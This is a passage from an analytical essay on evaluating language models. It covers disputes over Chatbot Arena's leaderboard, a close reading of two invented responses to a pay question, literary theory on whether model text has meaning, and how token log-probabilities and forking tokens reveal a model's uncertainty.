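The other main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was about unequal access to data. Developers who run their own models can keep all the prompts those models receive in battles. The paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. On their busiest days, Google's and OpenAI's models each appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for those of Reka, a small start-up.

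To measure the data's effect, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts on which a model judges the responses. It did little to improve performance on other tasks, as you would expect if the model had mostly learned to suit Arena's prompts and the judge's preferences.

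Arena pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Chatbot Arena's, which makes a gain on the leaderboard likely. But training on Arena's data could improve a model's results with ArenaHard's judge more than its results with human voters.

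Arena also rejected an early claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. It put the figure at 40.9% and said the critics had left out well-known open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It agreed that it showed the strongest models more often, and said this was to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but showing those models more often also gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

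### What changed, and what is still in dispute

Arena and its critics still disagree about whether private testing was fair. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. The critics found no private models from universities and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit several. Both accounts could be true, since a policy open to every developer could still mainly help companies with dozens of variants to test.

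Arena did change some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in October 2026, are broader but less exact, giving any model that was tested anonymously a preliminary score until it has "enough fresh votes". Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles. The critics had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially retired.

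The rules would also have stopped Meta from keeping an unreleased version of Maverick in second place. The leaderboard lists only models the public can use. If a developer wants a score listed shortly before a model's full release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Developers can still test several variants in private and withdraw any of them, and Arena still gives them the results and conversation data. An outsider therefore can't tell how many variants a developer tried before getting a score. The rules also can't prevent a developer from training the released model itself to please voters, in which case users get the same model that was ranked, including its jokes and emoji.

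Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of the policy, let developers choose a system prompt for a public model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as to use a friendlier tone or more lists. The October version no longer includes this permission. When readers compare a model's Arena rank with their own experience of it, the model may have had different instructions at the time of the votes.

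### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena was a university project when it introduced style control, and it is now a large business. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. Its chief executive announced that sales had reached an annual rate of more than $100 million by June 2026 (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). Constantin notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if they stopped ordering tests. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

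Some people argue that the money makes Arena more trustworthy. Its customers pay for an independent opinion. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) reports the argument that selling the top rank, even for hundreds of millions of dollars, would destroy the business. Angelopoulos also credits voters with helping to keep the platform free and independent.

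Others see a conflict of interest, because the companies that pay Arena are often the ones it ranks. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, warns that even the appearance of bias could damage public trust.

The first argument is convincing about bribery, which would be very damaging if it came out. It is less convincing about small decisions that nobody would call a bribe, such as how often a model appears in battles, when to retire it, or which features style control should include. Each decision can be defended on technical grounds and can also help some customers more than others. A company that depends on a few large customers may favor them without anyone intending it.

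Outsiders can check some of this because Arena publishes the code that calculates its scores and logs changes to its method. But it releases only part of its votes, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the full table or look for patterns in the votes it discards. People sometimes try to manipulate leaderboards with dishonest votes, and the public has to rely largely on Arena to detect those votes.

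## Reading two responses closely, step by step

Votes and judges' scores can show which model's responses people tend to prefer, but someone has to read a response to find out what it does with a prompt. Universities already teach close reading in steps. Sui and colleagues built their test of language models on one such method, CRIT, from the University of Texas at Austin. It has six steps. Students paraphrase a passage, observe features of its style, contextualize it by looking up relevant background, and analyze how the style and background fit together. They then argue for an interpretation and, finally, reflect.

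CRIT is for literature, which people read differently from most model responses. Sui and colleagues point out that readers expect a poem to have several reasonable interpretations, but don't expect this of a technical manual. People mostly use a model's response the way they use a manual, so how well it fits the prompt usually matters more than how rich its language is. There are also two texts to keep track of. A procedure for comparing two responses could therefore look like this:

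1. Read both responses to the end before judging either.
2. Write down the question that each response answers, and check both questions against the prompt.
3. Match the passages that do the same job.
4. Mark what only one response contains.
5. Look at tone, structure and what both responses leave out.
6. Write a claim about the difference and support it with quoted words.
7. Look for words that count against the claim, and change the claim if necessary.

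### One pair from start to finish

In this invented example, an employee sends two models the prompt "I found out that someone who joined my team last month earns more than I do. I've been here nine years. How do I bring this up with my manager?"

> Response D (invented): It's completely understandable to feel hurt by this. Ask for a meeting about your pay and bring a list of what you have achieved in the past year. Keep the conversation on your own work and don't mention your colleague. Managers respect people who know their value, so you have nothing to lose by asking.

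> Response E (invented): I'd first check whether your colleague has the same role as you. If so, you could say, "I've learned that a newer colleague earns more than I do, and I'd like to understand why." Your manager may not be able to discuss someone else's pay, but they should be able to explain how the company set yours and what would raise it.

On a first reading, D is warm and encouraging, while E is cooler and more careful. Writing this impression down is useful because a quick vote would probably reflect something similar, and the reader can then confirm or correct it in the later steps.

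The second step reveals the biggest difference. The user asks how to bring "this" up, and "this" is the fact that a newcomer earns more. E answers that question, but D explains how to ask for a raise instead. Someone who starts by comparing details may never notice that a very good response answers the wrong question.

Three parts of D correspond to parts of E. D's list of achievements and E's check on the colleague's role are both ways to prepare. D's third sentence and E's second give opposite advice on what to say about the colleague. D's last sentence predicts that the manager will react with respect, while E's last two predict that the manager may be unable to discuss part of the problem.

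Only D offers sympathy, but the employee never mentioned being hurt and might be angry or just puzzled. E is the only response that suggests a sentence to say to the manager. That sentence starts with "I've learned that", so the manager may well ask how. The prompt doesn't explain how the employee found out, and E has no advice for answering the question. If the employee saw a payroll file left on a printer, saying so could cause more trouble than the pay gap.

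D's confident tone depends on its last sentence. "Managers respect people who know their value" is a general claim with no evidence. The word "so" presents the reassurance "you have nothing to lose by asking" as a conclusion, but it wouldn't follow even if the claim were true, because a manager can respect someone and still turn them down or resent the request.

Neither response mentions the nine years. D's advice is to list achievements from "the past year", which drops the other eight. E contains nothing about length of service. Comparing the responses with each other won't reveal an omission they share, so this step requires rereading the prompt.

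A reader might first claim that D ignores the pay gap and replaces it with a request for a raise. The best evidence is "don't mention your colleague". But D's opening sentence counts against the claim, since "hurt by this" must refer to the gap. A more accurate claim is that D acknowledges the gap, advises the employee, without giving a reason, to leave it out of the meeting, and presents the request as free of risk.

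The best argument for D's advice appears only in E: "Your manager may not be able to discuss someone else's pay." If that is true, it may be wise to talk about one's own work instead. A reader who stopped at the first claim would have missed this argument and judged D too harshly.

### What the vote would have recorded

Suppose 100 people voted on this pair and 60 preferred D. That total wouldn't show how many of the 60 noticed that D had changed the question, or how many chose it because it promised that asking is safe.

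The close reading shows a developer what to fix. D would be better if it gave a reason for leaving out the colleague and dropped "nothing to lose". E would be better if it included advice on what to say if the manager asks how the employee found out. These changes might not win more votes, and removing that reassurance from D could lose some.

A careful reader could still vote for either response and give reasons. D's simple plan may be better for an employee who dreads the meeting, and E's question may be better for one who mainly wants an explanation. But a reader who votes for D now has to accept that its last sentence is a flaw.

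### Aids to reading in LLMbench

Berry built LLMbench to help with this kind of work. Its Compare mode shows two responses side by side, and readers can turn on four views of them. One shows token probabilities. The other three, Diff, Struct and Tone, use only the finished text.

The Diff view highlights words that appear in one response but not the other, and the two panels scroll together. Berry uses it to distinguish models that differ mainly in synonyms and minor phrasing from models that use quite different vocabularies for the same ideas. Readers can also put the same model in both panels to see how much its own wording varies.

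D and E share only ten distinct words. Eight are ordinary words such as "to" and "your", and the other two are "pay" and "colleague". The Diff view would therefore leave "colleague" unmarked in both responses, although they conflict most directly in their advice about the colleague. If it matches exact forms, it would also highlight "managers" in D and "manager" in E as if they were unrelated.

The Struct view puts each sentence on its own numbered line. It also highlights about 25 connectives, such as "however" and "therefore", with a note on what each one does. The numbering makes it easier to match passages and see differences in rhythm. In one of Berry's runs of the Calvino prompt, Gemini wrote 16 sentences averaging 20 words, and GPT-4o wrote 10 averaging 26.

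Berry says that this view leaves the analysis to the reader. A label could identify D's "so" as introducing a result, but it couldn't show that the result doesn't follow. The view also can't highlight the "because" missing from D's third sentence, which is one of the main findings of the reading.

The Tone view is based on the linguist Ken Hyland's work on metadiscourse, the words writers use to comment on their own claims or address their readers. It colors words in seven categories:

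| Category in LLMbench | Berry's examples |
|---|---|
| Hedges | might, perhaps, arguably |
| Boosters | clearly, certainly, must |
| Limiting terms | not, never, without |
| Attitude markers | important, surprising, problematic |
| Intensifiers | very, extremely, highly |
| Self-mentions | I, we, our |
| Engagement markers | you, consider, note, imagine |

A bar under each response shows the proportions. Berry reads a response with many hedges as cautious and one with many boosters as assertive, perhaps overconfident.

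This would partly work for the invented pair. E has "may" twice and "could" once, while D has no hedges, which fits the first impression of their tones. But D's most overconfident phrase, "nothing to lose", contains none of Berry's example boosters. The view would also probably count the "I" in E's "than I do" as a self-mention, even though it refers to the employee, in a sentence written for the employee to say.

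Berry cautions that Hyland developed the scheme for academic writing and that using it on model responses is an experiment. He thinks it carries over to some extent because models have learned from a lot of academic prose. It fits less well with typical chatbot habits, such as bulleted lists and phrases like "as an AI language model", and he would like a scheme made for them. For example, D opens by telling the reader that it is understandable to feel hurt, which academic authors rarely do, and none of the seven categories covers sympathy.

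Readers can also select words in either panel and attach a note. The six types of note come from critical code studies, a field that reads computer code as a cultural text as well as a set of instructions. Its scholars consider what a program does, what choices the programmer made and what social setting it came from. *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, an article on large AI models and the humanities, observes that these scholars have long recognized that code has a rhetorical side. Berry took the six types from work by Mark Marino, including a project the two of them did on ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Notes on the invented pair might look like this:

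| Type of note | Words selected | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | D: "the past year" | The employee has been there for nine. |
| Question | E: "I've learned that" | What if the manager asks how? |
| Metaphor | D: "nothing to lose" | Asking for a raise becomes a bet without a stake. |
| Pattern | E: "may", "could", "may not", "should" | Every sentence leaves some room for doubt. |
| Context | D: "don't mention your colleague" | Rules about discussing pay differ between countries. |
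| Critique | D: "so you have nothing to lose" | The conclusion doesn't follow. |

The types encourage readers to do more than find fault. However, each note has to be attached to specific words, so readers can't attach one to an omission. D's "past year" is a natural place for a note about the nine years, but E has no words that such a note could attach to. The types also don't show which notes matter most, and in this pair the question about "I've learned that" matters far more than the metaphor.

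Berry acknowledges that tools influence how people read. He displays the responses in a code editor, partly because this makes ordinary prose look slightly strange and easier to treat as an object of study. The views also influence readers, since someone looking at colored hedges will probably write about hedges. Reading the responses first with every view turned off reduces this risk.

### The objection that nobody meant anything

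All of this assumes that the words in D and E mean something. Some literary theorists deny that a text can mean anything without an author who intended it. The best-known argument comes from "Against Theory", a 1982 *Critical Inquiry* essay by Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. Lisa Siraganian defends it in *Against Theory, now with bots!* and retells its main example. Someone walking on a beach sees a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza behind. The walker may decide that something capable of intentions wrote the lines, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or that erosion produced the marks by accident. If erosion produced them, Knapp and Michaels argue, the marks only resemble words and have no meaning.

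Knapp and Michaels regard a text's meaning and its author's intention as the same thing. They applied this view to computers in the same essay, writing that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". Siraganian, whose examples were Siri and Alexa, thought computers were still not capable of them.

The question returned in Critical Inquiry's *Again Theory* (2023), an online forum about meaning and language models. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, says Knapp and Michaels's position in the forum implies that ChatGPT's texts are not really texts and that people who think they mean something are deluded, though perhaps pleasantly.

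The argument is most persuasive about ambiguous remarks. In *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, Michaels discusses the compliment "You're looking better", which can be kind or a dig at how someone looked before. To know which, a listener has to ask what the speaker meant. If people report only how the words strike them, nobody can be right or wrong. The same applies to D's opening. One reader may find "completely understandable to feel hurt" kind and another presumptuous. If nobody meant anything by it, no fact about the speaker could settle the disagreement.

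One reply is that people do recognize the words on the beach as words. The critic Toril Moi wonders how a reader could turn them back into mere marks without a "willed forgetting". Siraganian answers that anyone who reads the lines has already assumed that somebody intended them. It seems doubtful that people treat models this way. Someone can follow a chatbot's recipe, and notice that it leaves out the salt, without believing that anyone intended that particular recipe.

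Underwood (2023) gives a more general reply in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. Many twentieth-century linguists, critics and anthropologists saw language as a shared system that shapes what people can think, not just a tool for expressing private thoughts. On this view, "don't mention your colleague" has a meaning because English speakers share its words and grammar. Underwood argues that language models support this view because they succeeded by imitating large collections of writing instead of individual minds. But he adds that GPT-3 only became ChatGPT after training to distinguish its own words from the user's, so even a language model has to make some inferences about who is speaking.

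Shared language explains the plain sense of D and E well, but it helps less with a phrase that has two ordinary senses. Michaels's argument was strongest for such phrases.

Others take positions in between. Bajohr (2023) argues in *Dumb Meaning* that the correlations a model learns give its language a limited kind of meaning, which may not be "meaning proper" but is far more than syntax. Bunz (2026) argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that models calculate meaning, and that their way of doing so relates to the world very differently from ours, even when the results look alike. A reader who holds either view could interpret D's sympathy while doubting that it shows an understanding of hurt.

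In *What if?*, Bewes questions the theory even for human authors. He accepts that intentions contribute to what a work means but denies that they determine it. His example is Toni Morrison, who found the history of African Americans in books by Ernest Hemingway and Willa Cather, whatever those writers intended. Michaels replies that a book can reveal things about its author or its time that are not part of its meaning.

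Berry defends reading model responses by drawing on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who located the meaning of a text "in front of it" rather than behind it. On this view, readers should look at what a text opens up for them instead of trying to recover what the author had in mind. Berry concludes that the meaning of a model's response lies in "the cloud of near-equivalent alternatives" that the model did not produce.

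Ricoeur's idea supports reading D for what it offers the employee. It gives much weaker support to Berry's conclusion, because the alternatives are part of how the model produced the text, and users normally never see them. They seem to belong behind the text, where Ricoeur advised readers not to look. The reason to study them has to be what they show about the model.

Human intentions also matter when someone uses a response. If the employee says "I'd like to understand why" to the manager, the employee means something by it, and the manager will try to work out what. So even if Knapp and Michaels are right about E, its suggested sentence acquires a meaning in the meeting, which gives the employee a good reason to read it closely beforehand.

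### Which parts of a reading survive

If the objection holds, most of the worked reading is still valid after some rewording. "D advises the employee to leave out the colleague" becomes "a person who wrote these words would be advising the employee to leave out the colleague". Both responses still omit the nine years, and the conclusion after "so" still doesn't follow. Michaels himself separates what a statement means from whether it is true, so a reader can still check the claim about managers. Katz recalls that the writing teacher David Bartholomae insisted on asking a student what a text says instead of what it means, and most of the procedure needs only an answer to Bartholomae's question.

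Claims about purpose, such as "D is trying to avoid a conflict" or "E wants to protect the manager," have to be dropped because they assume someone who tries or wants. Readers easily make such claims because people normally talk about texts this way. Even if models have intentions, a few sentences of one response are poor evidence of what they are. An explanation of why a model produces so many reassurances should instead be based on how its developer trained it, for example whether voters or judges rewarded them.

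Katz's comparison with student essays may be a better guide than the poem on the beach. A student writing an essay for a class mainly wants to complete the assignment and get a satisfactory grade. The teacher learns more from how the student imitates academic writing than from the opinions in the essay. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings, so readers can reasonably ask which phrases in a response look likely to earn a good one. D's first and last sentences are obvious candidates.

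Knapp and Michaels would probably not object to much of this in practice. As Bewes points out, they wrote in 1982 that the practical stakes of the argument over intention "don't exist".

### Time, choice of example and expectations

D and E have 123 words between them, and a careful reading could easily take 20 minutes. At that rate, 500 pairs would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Real responses are often much longer; the two Calvino responses whose sentences Berry counted had 584 words in total. Anyone with a large set of responses therefore has to choose a few to read closely.

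The choice can mislead. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024) criticize scholars of AI for overestimating how much a single sample can explain. Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, compares the mistake to judging whether a die is fair from one throw. He agrees with their criticism but thinks reading individual responses is still worthwhile as part of a series. He argues that style only becomes visible across many texts, and that people can develop a feel for a model through long exposure, as sailors do for the sea. Someone who has read only D can't tell whether "nothing to lose" is one of the model's habits, but may recognize it as one after reading 50 of the model's responses.

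One of Bajohr's examples shows how far a good reading can go beyond its evidence. He discusses a blog post about an old comic strip in which a boy with a Bronx accent, who works at a fishing store, says "They pay me in woims." The post never identifies "woims" as worms. Instead, it suggests that the word might refer to work-life balance or come from swapping sounds in "warm coins". Bajohr calls this "referential drift" and describes it well. He then suggests that the drift occurs because GPT-4o has a token for "worms" but has to split "woims" into "wo" and "ims".

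Bajohr admits that the evidence is fragile. Nobody knows which model wrote the post or how much a person edited it, and its style is the main reason to think a model wrote it at all. He adds that most leading models would connect "woims" with "worms". His description of the post is still sound because it depends only on the words, but his explanation depends on facts about the author that he doesn't have.

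Readers also tend to find what they expect. In *How to recognize a poem when you see one*, the critic Stanley Fish describes a list of linguists' and critics' names that he had written on a classroom board. The layout was largely accidental, and one name had a question mark only because Fish couldn't remember how to spell it. He told his next class, which was studying religious poetry, that the list was a religious poem, and the students interpreted it as one. Skilled readers can find a meaning in almost anything, so supporting quotations are not enough to establish a claim.

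The same could happen with D and E. Someone who expects D's model to flatter will notice "completely understandable" and "know their value", while someone who expects E's model to be cold will notice that E opens with doubt about whether the complaint is justified. Hiding the models' names helps, and so does trying each criticism on the other response. "Leaves out the nine years" fits both, so it isn't a difference. "Guesses how the manager will behave" also fits both, because E assumes the manager should be able to explain the employee's pay. "Gives no reason for its main advice" fits only D.

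Experienced readers have this problem too. Three who took Sui and colleagues' multiple-choice test on literary passages picked the accepted answer between 61.5% and 74.7% of the time. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable interpretations, since the accepted answers came from good student essays.

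## Reading the token probabilities behind each response

A careful reader of response D can show that "you have nothing to lose by asking" doesn't follow from what comes before it, but can't tell from the text whether the model was almost certain to write those words or nearly wrote something more cautious. Some companies return token probabilities with a response, which partly answer this question.

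### Log-probabilities and entropy

At each position, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the version that includes the temperature, T:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

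A token whose score is 1 point higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at a temperature of 1. It is zero for a token that is certain and negative for any other. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model labeling the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot". The label "Neutral" has a log-probability of -0.0214 (a probability of 97.9%), and "Positive" has -4.8219 (0.8%). Many people would call that sentence mildly negative, so a high probability doesn't make a label right.

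Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 70% is -0.357, so the logarithms for 50 tokens with that probability add up to -17.8, which again corresponds to a probability of about 2 in 100 million.

A log-probability describes one token. Entropy describes how evenly the model spread its probability over all the candidates for a position:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all candidates)

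Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. If one candidate has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely candidates.

### Reading a text with its alternatives

Berry treats each word in a response, like the response itself, as one draw among many, so he wants readers to look at the other candidates as well as the word that appears. Comparing two models then includes comparing their uncertainty as well as their texts, since one model may have assigned most of the probability to a single word where the other spread it across several.

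His precedent is *10 PRINT*, a 2013 book by Nick Montfort and nine co-authors about a one-line BASIC program. On a Commodore 64, the program keeps printing one of two diagonal lines at random, forming an endless maze. Someone who sees many mazes can tell what the program fixes, such as the two shapes, and what it leaves to chance.

A language model's response is harder to read this way than the maze. Each diagonal in the maze is equally likely to lean either way, regardless of what came before, so swapping one doesn't affect the others. But swapping one token in a response can change the probabilities of every token after it, so a list of alternatives shows what the next token could have been but not how the response would have continued.

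Close alternatives are also less common than Berry's argument suggests. In one Gemini run of the Calvino prompt, the tokens in the response had an average probability of 73.2%, so most of them were probably much more likely than any alternative.

### Position 26

Berry's main example is the 26th token of each response to the Calvino prompt. Just before it, Gemini had written that the essay explores humanity and technology, ending on the word "particularly", and GPT-4o had placed Calvino's lecture in Turin in 1967.

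| Candidates at position 26 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First | "the", 15.11% | "and", 49.27% |
| Second | "through", 13.91% | period, 37.19% |
| Third | "in", 12.80% | "as", 8.17% |
| Fourth | "concerning", 11.76% | comma, 4.73% |
| Fifth | "themes", 11.76% | "during", 0.36% |
| All others | 34.66% | 0.28% |

The sampler picked "concerning" for Gemini and "and" for GPT-4o. No token was strongly favored for Gemini, and three were more likely than "concerning". For GPT-4o, the probability was mostly split between continuing the sentence and ending it. Berry says continuing was roughly twice as likely as ending it. The four listed tokens that continue the sentence total 62.5%, or 1.7 times the 37.2% for the period.

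Every other candidate at Gemini's position either fits before the words that follow, "themes that resonate strongly with contemporary discussions", or starts that phrase. For example, "particularly the themes that resonate" works as well as "particularly concerning themes that resonate". Berry thinks a different word would have changed the shape of the argument, and that "the" would have led to an entirely different grammatical structure. Gemini might have gone in another direction after "the", but we can't tell from the list of candidates whether it would have.

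### Why Gemini's entropy is too low

LLMbench reported an entropy of 2.315 bits for Gemini at this position and 1.567 bits for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure leaves out more than a third of the probability, since its five listed candidates add up to only 65.34%. Dividing each by 0.6534 rescales them to 23.1%, 21.3%, 19.6%, 18.0% and 18.0%, which have the reported entropy of 2.315 bits.

The entropy of five candidates is at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Gemini's figure is almost at this maximum, and it doesn't depend on how many other tokens share the missing 34.66% of the probability.

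The listed probabilities also set a minimum for the true entropy. Without rescaling, the five candidates contribute 1.91 bits. Tokens further down the list can't have more than 11.76% each, or they would be higher up. The entropy is lowest if as few tokens as possible share the missing probability, which means two with 11.76% and one with 11.14%. These add 1.08 bits, so the minimum is about 3.0 bits. If 100 tokens shared the missing probability equally, the total would be about 4.7 bits.

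GPT-4o's five candidates cover 99.72% of its probability, so its true entropy is about 1.6 bits, close to the reported figure. Berry was right that Gemini was less certain here, but the gap between the models is at least 1.4 bits instead of 0.75. LLMbench's figures correspond to about five equally likely options for Gemini and three for GPT-4o, but the true number for Gemini is at least eight.

The candidates listed for each token commonly leave out some of the probability. *logprobe 0.1.0*, the documentation for a program that checks log-probability data, gives an example from the old model GPT-2 in which the top five candidates miss 30% of the probability on average. It describes the entropy calculated from the rescaled probabilities as a lower bound on the full entropy, while *logprobe 0.4.0*, the documentation for a later version, warns that it can be too high or too low. The earlier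 description is correct if the listed candidates are the most likely ones, because leaving out the rest and rescaling always makes the probabilities more concentrated.

Asking for more candidates helps. In the program's test of GPT-4o-mini on creative writing, the top 20 candidates missed only 1.15%. If LLMbench rescales five candidates throughout, its entropy graph flattens the highest peaks, which are what a reader would use it to find.

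### Counting divergent and uncertain positions

LLMbench also counted 281 "diverge" points, positions where the two responses had different tokens. GPT-4o's response had 287 tokens, so the two matched at only six positions.

Comparing two responses position by position mostly shows that the texts were misaligned. "I can't lend you money this time" and "Sadly I can't lend you money this time" are nearly identical, but they differ at all seven positions they share because "Sadly" shifts every other word by one place. Two texts on the same subject could easily match at six positions just because both use "the" and commas so often.

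Berry recognizes that position 26 falls at different points in the two arguments and calls this a finding. It is, but readers can already see it from the openings, and the count of 281 adds little. Software that lined up matching passages before counting would give a more useful number.

The count of "uncertain" positions measures only the length of the response. It was 399, exactly the number of tokens in Gemini's response. Berry describes the button as taking readers to the positions with the highest entropy, but it seems to include every position, perhaps sorted from most to least uncertain.

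The third count is more informative because it has a threshold. It found 174 "forks", positions where the chosen token had a probability below 70%. Berry doesn't say whether this count combines both responses. If it does, forks make up about 25% of their 686 tokens.

### Uncertain words and words that matter

Berry warns that high entropy can come from a real turning point in an argument or from an arbitrary choice between near-synonyms. The invented response about the sister shows the difference. Suppose that after "I can't lend you money", the model's candidates were "this" (as in "this time") at 45%, a period at 30%, "right" (as in "right now") at 15%, and "anymore" at 10%. The entropy is 1.8 bits. What matters to someone whose sister keeps asking is whether the reply leaves a later loan open. "This time" and "right now" do, while the other two don't. Grouped this way, the choice is 60%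 to 40%, and the entropy is just under 1 bit.

Readers can group candidates this way when the next word or two settles the meaning. When the effect comes later, they have to let the model continue from each candidate and read the results. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this systematically with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*.

They started with one response to a question, usually with step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. At each position, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5%. For each candidate, they had the model finish the response 30 times and used a second model to extract the final answers. They looked for positions where the mix of answers changed suddenly, which they called forking tokens.

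In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common final answer among continuations until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The response then also falsely claimed that Sara had appeared in the film the question asked about. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the model's confidence at about 40% at the first token of this response and nearly 100% at the last, so a confident final answer can depend on one word chosen by chance much earlier.

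In a response to a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9 m/s² but then incorrectly answered 9.8. For the first digit of the answer, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%. In a sentence about Calvino, GPT-4o's choice between "and" and a period was similarly uncertain, but the period might have changed only the sentence's length.

Some forks occurred at tokens a reader would probably ignore. In a math problem about electricity costs, the most common answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the beginning.

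| Bigelow and colleagues' results | Responses with a sudden change | Chance of avoiding a major shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Math, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| Math, open answers (GSM8k) | 27% | 18% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Linking several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

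The last column estimates the chance that the sampler completes a response without picking a candidate that greatly changes the mix of answers. For a question with two possible answers, a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8 would count. These chances are low because small risks add up over many positions. If each of 60 positions had a 2% chance of a major shift, the response would avoid one only about 30% of the time.

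The estimates in this column may be too low. The sampler already produces likely continuations more often than unlikely ones, so Bigelow and colleagues counted likelihood twice when they also weighted each continuation by its probability. When continuations are long, a few of the 30 could determine most of the result, and some apparent shifts would then be noise. The study also tested only one model, which is now old, on only about 30 questions per task.

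Later work supports the general pattern. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes long stretches where the mix of answers is stable or drifts slowly, separated by sudden changes, sometimes after a single token. Using more continuations per position smooths the stable stretches but doesn't remove the changes at the main forks.

Testing every position is expensive. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens, or $2, per response. *Forking Fast* explores reducing this cost by taking fewer samples or testing only every few tokens or sentences. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to choose a few positions, generates several continuations from each, and takes a majority vote on the answer. This is much cheaper, but a rule based on confidence alone could pick a position like Gemini's "particularly", where the choice of word may hardly matter.

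Someone reading two responses closely can choose positions by meaning instead. If a claim about response A depends on "this time", the reader can cut the response just before those words and have the model continue 20 times from "this" and 20 times from a period. At 100 tokens per continuation, that takes only 4,000 tokens. The service has to let the model continue a partly written response, and not every service does.

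### Earlier tools

Before LLMbench, readers used token probabilities mainly to catch machine-written text. *GLTR* (2019) presents a tool for this. *DeepTrust* (2022) explains that the tool shows each word's probability under a language model, its rank among the candidates, and the entropy at that point. Text generators of the time tended to pick highly ranked words, so a text with very few low-ranked words looked suspicious. The tool raised the share of generated texts that people detected by 18 percentage points.

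GLTR uses its own model to analyze a text, so a reader could check any response for unlikely words without access to the model that wrote it. However, the probabilities come from GLTR's model, and the model that wrote the response may have had quite different alternatives. DeepTrust notes that the tool works less well on text from models unlike its own.

*Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (2022) describes LMdiff, which compares the probabilities of two models and suggests texts worth examining. Both models score the same text, so the positions match if they divide it into the same tokens. This avoids the problem with LLMbench's 281 points. A reader could give both models the sentence "Managers respect people who know their value" and see which assigns a lower probability to each word. The comparison doesn't show what either model would have written.

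### Which models return probabilities

Many leading models no longer return log-probabilities. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave them out of any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but it can be for some smaller or older models, including GPT-6.1 Terra. Berry and *logprobe 0.1.0* both list Anthropic's Claude among the models that don't return log-probabilities.

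Google has changed several times which Gemini models return logprobs. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* lost access to them for Gemini 2.5 without an announcement, though they still worked for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes the same loss with newer models. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug and learned that it was intentional for all the 3.X models. Logprobs were working again for Gemini 2.5 Flash by then.

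Google's reply gave no reason, but it may be that log-probabilities reveal a lot about a model. Chauvin and colleagues cite studies that used them to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's internal design.

Probabilities are still available for many other models. When Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 model services on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many companies' models, 164 (23%) returned between 5 and 20 candidates per token. These included models from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. LLMbench can also connect to models on the reader's own computer, though what it can show depends on the software that runs them. For now, this kind of reading works best for older and open models. A scholar of generated text can learn a lot from those, but a company choosing between the newest models often can't use this method.

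Even if companies returned token probabilities, reasoning would make them harder to interpret. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which users often can't see, before it starts its response. It may settle the choice between telling the sister and staying silent during those steps. The first word of the response could then have a probability of 99%, even if the model would reach the opposite answer in a third of its runs.

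### Comparing the numbers across models and runs

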